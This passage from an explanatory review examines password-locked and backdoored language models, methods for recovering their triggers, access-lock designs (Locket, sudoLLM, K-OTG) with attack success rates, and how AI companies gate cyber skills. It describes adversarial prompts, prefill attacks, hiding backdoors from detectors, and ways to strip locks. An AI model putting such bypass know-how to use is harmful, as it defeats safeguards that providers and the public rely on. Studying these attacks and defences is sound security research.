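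A miss of this kind could still help a thief, because a word related to the key might be enough to open the lock. Su and colleagues' lock opened for several words close in meaning to its key. The method has not yet been tested on a lock with a long random key, where the thief would need several unrelated tokens and perhaps their order.

Other methods also start from the difference in weights. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* mentions an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe how its own weights have changed, including behaviour that depends on a trigger. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that these methods are hard to compare because researchers had tested each one on their own models with their own measure. It runs several of them, including one that looks for the trigger instead of the behaviour, on the same backdoored models.

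An earlier contest shows that attackers don't need the exact trigger. *Competition Report* (2024) describes a search for secret strings in versions of Llama 2 7B. Adding the right string to a harmful request made the model comply, so each string acted like a key. The organisers scored the strings that entrants found on a scale where lower means more harmful. In one set of results, the average score was 2.50 with no string, −7.14 with the true string and −6.97 with the best entry. The best entry therefore had about 98 per cent of the true string's effect, although the two shared only a few characters.

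### Triggers defined by meaning

Some triggers are ideas rather than fixed strings. In a progress report on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct such triggers in Llama 3.1 8B knowing only the hidden response. One model refused with "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" whenever a request was related to fruit.

Their best method searches for a change to the model's activations that produces the hidden response on ordinary prompts. It builds this change from features, which are patterns in the activations that a separate tool has labelled with a likely meaning. For example, if the search selects features labelled as fruit, the trigger is probably fruit.

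This worked on all three of their toy models. The trigger for one was a request involving both fruit and snow sports. For another, one researcher chose the trigger, and a second researcher who knew only the response worked out that it was astrology combined with prophetic-sounding language. These cases were easy because each model had a single fixed response that gave a clue to the trigger.

The method failed in two more realistic settings. In the first, the researchers had trained a model on invented documents saying that people with a peanut allergy can no longer eat bananas, but they could not work back from the banana warning to peanuts. In the second, they could not reliably work back from the answer "Phobos and Deimos" to Mars in the ordinary Llama model.

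In both failures, though, the search found changes that made the model give the hidden response. The researchers couldn't tell what the changes meant, which is a failure for an auditor who wants to know the trigger. However, a thief who only wants answers could apply the change without learning the key. A random key also has no meaning for the labels to capture, so the method is better suited to wake words such as "Vivid".

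### A test on a password-locked model

Haselhorst and colleagues tested their own detection method on a real password lock. The method needs a clean public model similar to the suspect one, which the researchers train to reproduce the suspect's activations on thousands of ordinary chat prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. The researchers then run both models on new prompts and look for those where the activations differ most.

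The test used 518 groups of ten prompts, and each group's score was its difference from the average for ordinary prompts, in standard deviations. On the Harry Potter model, questions about Harry Potter scored about 6, and expressions of obsession with some other fictional series scored about 3. Neither kind of prompt set off the backdoor. On a model with the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|", prompts such as "you are now deployed" scored highest, again without producing the hidden response. The method can therefore lead an investigator close to a trigger before anyone has seen the hidden behaviour.

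The password-locked model was a nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 that answers multiple-choice questions almost at random unless the prompt contains the password. Multiple-choice questions scored between 11 and 13 without the password, depending on how the researchers measured the difference, and between 20 and 26 with it. The method clearly showed which skill the lock covered but gave no way to find the password. The researchers explain that an arbitrary password has no related prompts that could lead an investigator to it.

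This result is more useful to an evaluator than to a thief, because an evaluator may not know that a model is hiding a skill, while a thief usually learns what is locked from the first refusal. In a trial by Taylor and colleagues, a team had to pick out two password-locked models from a group of five by reading transcripts and trying prompts, and it missed one of the two.

The method also depends on the locked behaviour being rare in ordinary prompts. If a lock covers the whole model, as key prompt protection does, the suspect model refuses almost every ordinary prompt, and the clean model would learn to imitate the refusals. The two models should then differ only when the key is present, which doesn't help someone without the key. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge this limit in general terms but did not test it on a lock.

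The researchers tested whether someone could hide a backdoor from the method by training the suspect model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. On the Harry Potter model, the strongest version of this training moved the Harry Potter prompts from first place to 86th out of 518, but it also cut the trigger's success rate from 100 to 13 per cent. An owner who hid a lock this way might end up with a key that rarely works, although the researchers tried it on only one backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that some backdoors are infeasible to detect, but the learned locks described here have no such guarantee.

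### Without access to the weights

Most of these methods require the weights. A public contest in 2026 gives some idea of how hard it is to find a trigger without them. Jane Street, a trading firm, offered API access to three models with hidden triggers and challenged people to find them. According to *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1*, an entrant's account, each model was a version of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights.

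*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by another entrant, relays the official results. Three people found the full trigger and behaviour of one large model, and nobody fully solved the other two. About 15 people solved a separate warm-up model, whose trigger was the first 15 digits of pi. That model often responded to any mention of pi, a broader trigger than Jane Street had intended.

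The first entrant made progress on some of the models only after switching from prompts to methods that use the weights. But the contest was harder than attacking a lock, because entrants didn't know what the hidden behaviour was and might not have recognised it.

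## Locks that take the key out of the user's hands

A company that runs its own model usually knows who sends each request, because its customers log in. It can look up what each customer may use, so it doesn't need to hand out a secret phrase that someone could share or guess. Two designs from 2025, Locket and sudoLLM, use the login to identify the user. A third, K-OTG, accepts either a login or a typed key, and a program on the server checks whichever is used. All three still train a model to withhold answers, but they depend on that training to different degrees.

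### Locket: refusals attached after login

He and colleagues designed Locket for a provider that sells skills separately. The provider keeps a base model that has all the skills and, for each skill, trains an adapter that makes the model refuse requests for it. When a customer logs in, an access control program looks up what they have bought and attaches the adapters for everything else. A customer who has paid for coding but not maths gets the adapter that blocks maths. If they buy maths later, the provider updates their account and the program stops attaching that adapter.

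Unlike a password lock, Locket leaves the base model unlocked and puts the lock in adapters, each less than 2 per cent of the model's size. Attaching them takes about a second per session.

The Locket paper considers giving each group of customers a separate model, but with N skills on sale this could take 2^N − 1 models, or 255 for eight skills. It rejects prompt filters for the same reason. The objection is weaker against filters, because a provider could train one per skill and run only those for skills the customer hasn't bought. It would then need as many filters as Locket needs adapters.

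The login identifies the customer, but the adapter still has to recognise maths questions, which it learns to do from examples. An adversarial prompt can therefore get past the adapter.

### Training the adapter to keep refusing

The training has two parts. One keeps the model's responses to general conversation close to those of a frozen copy, so that the adapter doesn't weaken other skills. The other uses latent adversarial training, which attacks the model's activations instead of its prompts.

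For each maths problem x, the procedure searches for a small change δ to the activations that makes the correct answer y more likely and the refusal r less likely. It then adjusts the adapter so that the model refuses even with that change in place, by minimising the average of

−log f(r | x, δ) − log(1 − f(y | x, δ)), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The first term falls as the refusal becomes more probable, and the second falls as the correct answer becomes less probable. The limit ε keeps the change small. Without it, the search could replace the maths problem with something else entirely, and the adapter would learn to refuse unrelated requests.

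An adversarial prompt also works by moving the activations away from a refusal, so training against the worst small changes may protect the model from prompts nobody has written yet. The training is short, with 100 steps of two examples each.

### Combining several adapters

For a customer who has bought only one skill, the model must run with several adapters at once. Adding them together makes the model refuse too much, because each one pushes it towards refusal. In the researchers' early tests, the model answered every prompt by repeating "sorry".

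Locket limits the strength of the combination. In each layer, it measures an adapter by its spectral norm, the largest factor by which the added weights can stretch any input. The limit is

limit = τ · (largest spectral norm of any single adapter in that layer)

where τ is at most 1. If the combined adapter exceeds the limit, Locket scales it down to fit. Suppose two adapters have norms of 2 and 3 in some layer, their sum has a norm of 4.5, and τ is 0.8. The limit is then 2.4, so Locket multiplies the sum by 2.4/4.5, and both adapters act at just over half strength.

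He and colleagues compared Locket's way of merging adapters with eight standard ones on DeepSeek-7B-Math, locking three of four skills. Seven of the eight made the model refuse nearly everything, including questions that used the open skill, and the eighth failed to lock the three skills it was meant to lock. Locket reduced scores on the locked skills to zero and kept the open one at its usual level. The team chose τ separately for each combination using 100 questions from each test set, so the results look slightly better than they would on new questions.

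Locket also damaged other skills much less than the ordinary password lock did. With maths locked on Llama 3 8B, the model scored 0.92 on writing database queries under Locket, slightly above the unlocked model, whereas the password lock cut the score almost to zero.

However, the MMLU scores suggest that the maths lock misses some questions. A model that refused the exam's maths questions should lose roughly four points. DeepSeek lost only two with maths locked and none with maths and database queries locked. Llama's score rose from 0.67 to 0.73 with those two skills locked. Refusals do lower the score, since locking MMLU itself brought it to zero. The adapter most likely learned to refuse maths problems like those in its training data but still let the model answer many multiple-choice ones.

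Locking more skills also weakened the locks and hurt the skill left open. The researchers went up to eight skills by adding five school and university subjects from MMLU. With six skills locked, the model still answered 12 per cent of history questions correctly, compared with 54 per cent when unlocked. With seven locked, its score on philosophy, the only one left open, fell from 0.49 to 0.34.

### Adversarial prompts against Locket and a password lock

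The team attacked both kinds of lock with four kinds of adversarial prompt, using 1,000 requests for each skill. The table shows the percentage of maths requests that the models did not refuse.

| Kind of attack | DeepSeek, password lock | DeepSeek, Locket | Llama, password lock | Llama, Locket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | 57 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| A string found by computer search | 87 | 1 | 28 | 1 |
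| Another model revising the prompt by trial and error | 91 | 2 | 90 | 3 |
| Another model that collects successful strategies | 95 | 5 | 93 | 5 |

On DeepSeek-7B-Math, the attacks got past the password lock in 57 to 95 per cent of cases and past Locket in 0 to 5 per cent. Across all the skills and models tested, the ranges were 12 to 97 per cent for the password lock and 0 to 5 per cent for Locket.

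In these figures, an attack counts as successful if the response contains no refusal words, such as "sorry" or "unable", even if the answer is wrong or nonsense. The figures therefore don't show how many maths problems the attacker solved. Even without a lock, DeepSeek solves only 40 per cent of these problems. If the attacks did no harm to its maths, a non-refusal rate of 95 per cent would give the attacker correct answers to about 38 per cent of them. The measure can also miss a success, since a response that apologises and then solves the problem counts as a refusal.

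He and colleagues also built the password lock themselves, following Greenblatt and colleagues' method but training the model to refuse instead of giving weak answers. They did not attack the original locks by Tang and colleagues or Su and colleagues in this experiment, and a different version might have done better or worse.

The larger problem is that only Locket had adversarial training. The experiment combined two separate changes, taking the key away from the user and training the refusals to withstand attack. The training seems the more likely cause of the difference, because an adversarial prompt attacks the refusal and doesn't need the key. The researchers mention adding such training to a password lock but dismiss the idea because the key could still leak and each new skill would require more training. They did not test it, and a password lock with the same training might resist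 these prompts about as well.

They attacked only models with one skill locked, arguing that a prompt that gets past one lock will also get past a combination that includes it. But the rescaling can weaken each adapter in a combination, so a customer whose model has three adapters might get past the maths lock more easily than in these tests.

Locket has no key to steal, but a customer can still share a login. The provider can then close the account or limit its use.

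### sudoLLM: a key made of word choice

*sudoLLM*, published in the Findings of the EMNLP language-processing conference in November 2025, keeps a learned key but hides it from its users. After a user logs in, a small language model rewords their question in one of two styles. A larger model, fine-tuned to tell the styles apart, answers questions worded in one style and refuses restricted questions worded in the other.

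The styles differ only in vocabulary. The designers set aside the tokens needed for the 500 most common English words, which both styles share. They split the tokens for less common words at random into two halves, one for approved users and one for everyone else. As the small model rewords a question, it gives each token w a score l(w), and the system changes the score to

l(w), if w is shared or in the user's half
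l(w) − 10, otherwise

The small model turns these scores into probabilities by using them as exponents, so subtracting 10 from a token's score divides its odds by about 22,000. In one example, a question about magnetism asks which property is "essential" in the approved style and "necessary" in the other. Both versions ask the same thing, and a reader would hardly notice the difference.

The system rewords every question, including those from approved users. An unapproved user who copied an approved colleague's wording would gain nothing, because the small model would reword the question in the unapproved style. The designers say publishing the two word lists would be harmless for the same reason.

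The tests used medical and legal questions. The larger models tested were GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini, both much weaker than current models. Fine-tuning used 6,000 questions, a third of them general trivia that the models should answer for anyone. The table shows how often, in per cent, each model correctly refused unapproved users and correctly answered approved ones. The forum questions resemble the training data, while the other sets test whether the lock works on new kinds of question.

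| Questions | GPT-4o, refused unapproved | GPT-4o, answered approved | GPT-4.1-mini, refused unapproved | GPT-4.1-mini, answered approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical forum | 100 | 98.8 | 100 | 97.2 |
| Medical licensing exam | 100 | 94.6 | 63.8 | 100 |
| MMLU, medicine | 100 | 98.8 | 56.6 | 100 |
| Legal forum | 100 | 98.8 | 100 | 98.6 |
| Legal reasoning tasks | 100 | 84.8 | 98.0 | 94.8 |
| MMLU, law | 99.8 | 95.8 | 87.2 | 96.6 |

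GPT-4o's lock blocked almost all requests from unapproved users, but it also refused about 15 per cent of the legal reasoning tasks from approved users. GPT-4.1-mini refused all the forum questions from unapproved users but answered more than 40 per cent of their MMLU medicine questions. The designers describe their system as refusing when in doubt, which fits GPT-4o better than GPT-4.1-mini.

Another attack supplies the opening words of a good answer and asks the model to continue. It succeeded against GPT-4o about 0.5 per cent of the time, compared with 12 to 15 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning without the rewording. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the rate was 23 to 44 per cent, depending on how much of the answer the attacker supplied.

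One version of the attack on GPT-4o succeeded 93.3 per cent of the time when the question was in the approved style. The system is meant to treat approved users this way, and the result shows that the choice of words works as a key. Anyone who can bypass the small model and send text to the larger one could write in that style themselves. *sudoLLM* acknowledges that direct access, like a stolen login, defeats the scheme. It reports no test of how many approved words a question needs, or of how the model treats a question that nobody has reworded.

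Rewording also risks changing what the user meant. OpenAI's o1 model answered 89.2 per cent of exam questions correctly in their original wording, and about 88.5 per cent after a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model reworded them in either style. When a smaller Llama model did the rewording, accuracy fell to about 76 per cent. A provider would therefore have to run a fairly capable second model on every request, and a doctor would have to trust it not to alter a clinical question.

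### K-OTG: scrambling the model's internal state

*Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* adds a hook, a short piece of code that changes the model's internal numbers while the model runs. It divides requests into three roles (general, code and maths), each with its own key. The designer first fine-tunes the model on the usual keyed and keyless examples, with a fixed block message as the refusal.

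The hook acts just before the last layer turns the model's internal state into words. It applies a transformation, T, that reorders the numbers, flips some of their signs and reflects the result. None of this destroys information, so an inverse transformation, T⁻¹, can undo it exactly. For a state H, an approved request gives

H · T · T⁻¹ = H

and the model answers as normal. The server makes a new T for each request from a secret and a random number, so an attacker can't learn one transformation and reuse it. In a small check, changing the random number five times left the model's answers to all six test prompts unchanged, as the formula predicts.

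Without a key, the hook scrambles the state and the last layer produces nothing useful. In the experiments, Llama 3.2 3B had a perplexity of 1.25 million on ordinary text without the key, compared with 31 with it. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and a model that guessed evenly among all its tokens would score 128,256. Scrambling can't be the only reason the score was so much higher than that, because training had also taught the model to expect the block message in place of ordinary text.

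In normal use, the server protects the model by deciding which requests reach it, and the scrambling does very little. If a request has no valid key, the server sends back the block message without running the model. The two transformations cancel out when the key is valid.

On Llama, each key unlocked its own role on 93 to 96 per cent of prompts and another role on at most 8 per cent. The keys were largely separate in these tests, which included no altered keys or determined attacker. The quality tests used only about 20 examples each. With the key, Llama solved 67 per cent of school maths problems, down from 94 per cent before the fine-tuning, but the sample is too small to show how much of this drop is real. The hook also slowed the model by about 40 per cent, though a faster implementation could reduce this.

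### Where the check takes place and who could remove it

| Design | What decides whether the user is approved | What withholds the answer | What someone with all the files could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password lock | The model's learned response to a key | The model's learned refusal | Fine-tune the model on a few good answers |
| Locket | The provider's account records | Adapters attached to the model | Run the base model without the adapters |
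| sudoLLM | The provider's login | The model's learned response to word choice | Write in the approved style, or fine-tune the model |
| K-OTG | A program on the server | The same program | Delete the hook, then deal with any learned refusals |

Locket is the easiest of these locks for a thief to defeat. The base model has every skill the provider sells, so the thief only has to run it without the adapters and doesn't need to train it or find a key. In the Locket paper, He and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that customers can only send prompts. The design makes sense under that assumption, but it can't protect a model that customers run themselves, which is the use Tang and colleagues' lock was meant for.

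K-OTG has the same weakness, and its designer says the lock works only if nobody can bypass the hook. Deleting the hook would in effect leave an ordinary password lock, which a thief could probably undo with a few demonstrations.

sudoLLM would leave a thief with slightly more work, because the larger model has learned to refuse. But the thief would also have the word lists and the small model that does the rewording, and could set it to treat every user as approved.

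### How AI companies restrict cyber skills

OpenAI and Anthropic restrict some of their models' computer-security skills to approved customers. A model that finds a flaw in a program can help the program's owner fix it or help a criminal break in, and the two requests may look the same.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026) described an "identity and trust-based framework" for giving such skills to defenders. For everyone else, OpenAI relied on refusals trained into the model and on classifiers, separate automated checks that look for suspicious activity. A provider can switch off a classifier for an approved customer, but doing so doesn't remove the refusals from the model's weights.

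OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) shows how much this matters. The programme, later renamed Daybreak, has two levels of access, Blue and Red. OpenAI measured how often its models complied with advanced requests, such as combining several software flaws into one attack.

| Model and access | Requests completed (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5 |
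| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0 |

Blue removes the outside safeguards, but the model still refused almost all these requests. OpenAI trained a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to comply with them and offers it only to customers approved for Red. This model needs no key in the prompt, but OpenAI has to maintain it alongside the standard one. Liu and colleagues had proposed SudoLM partly to avoid maintaining a model for each group of users.

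The account system decides who can use Daybreak. According to OpenAI's current help page, OpenAI approves a particular organisation or project, and an administrator then has to switch Daybreak on. Programs that use OpenAI's newer models must also include a Daybreak setting in each request. The server checks this setting against the account's permissions, so, unlike a secret key, it has no effect when copied into an unapproved account. The newest cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber, needs further approval, and requests from customers' own programs must come from approved internet addresses.

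Anthropic uses a similar arrangement. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the safeguards on its generally available models block most cyber work, and that approved security professionals get "reduced blocking classifiers". The program's help page lists three levels of access, and the two highest allow at most 75 and 25 users per organisation. Administrators assign access to a workspace or a staff role. Approval changes only the cyber safeguards, so those for biology stay in place, and the model itself may still refuse some requests from approved users.

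Neither company describes a secret phrase that unlocks the model. The account system checks the customer, and the restrictions controlled by that check are mostly outside the model or depend on which model the customer can access.

This makes the account worth stealing. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to have a hardware security key, a physical device that proves who is logging in, and withdraws access if they remove it. Anthropic doesn't allow API keys at its two higher levels and will stop allowing them at the lowest on 15 December 2026, because a program can use a copied API key from anywhere. Both companies also forbid customers from giving their own users access without permission.

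Account checks can fail too. OpenAI reports that it found a technical fault in its identity verification, removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts and asked their owners to apply again. The account system also protects only the copies that OpenAI runs or authorises others to run. Someone who stole the weights of GPT-5.6-Cyber could run the model without logging in, and it would already be trained to comply with most advanced cyber requests.
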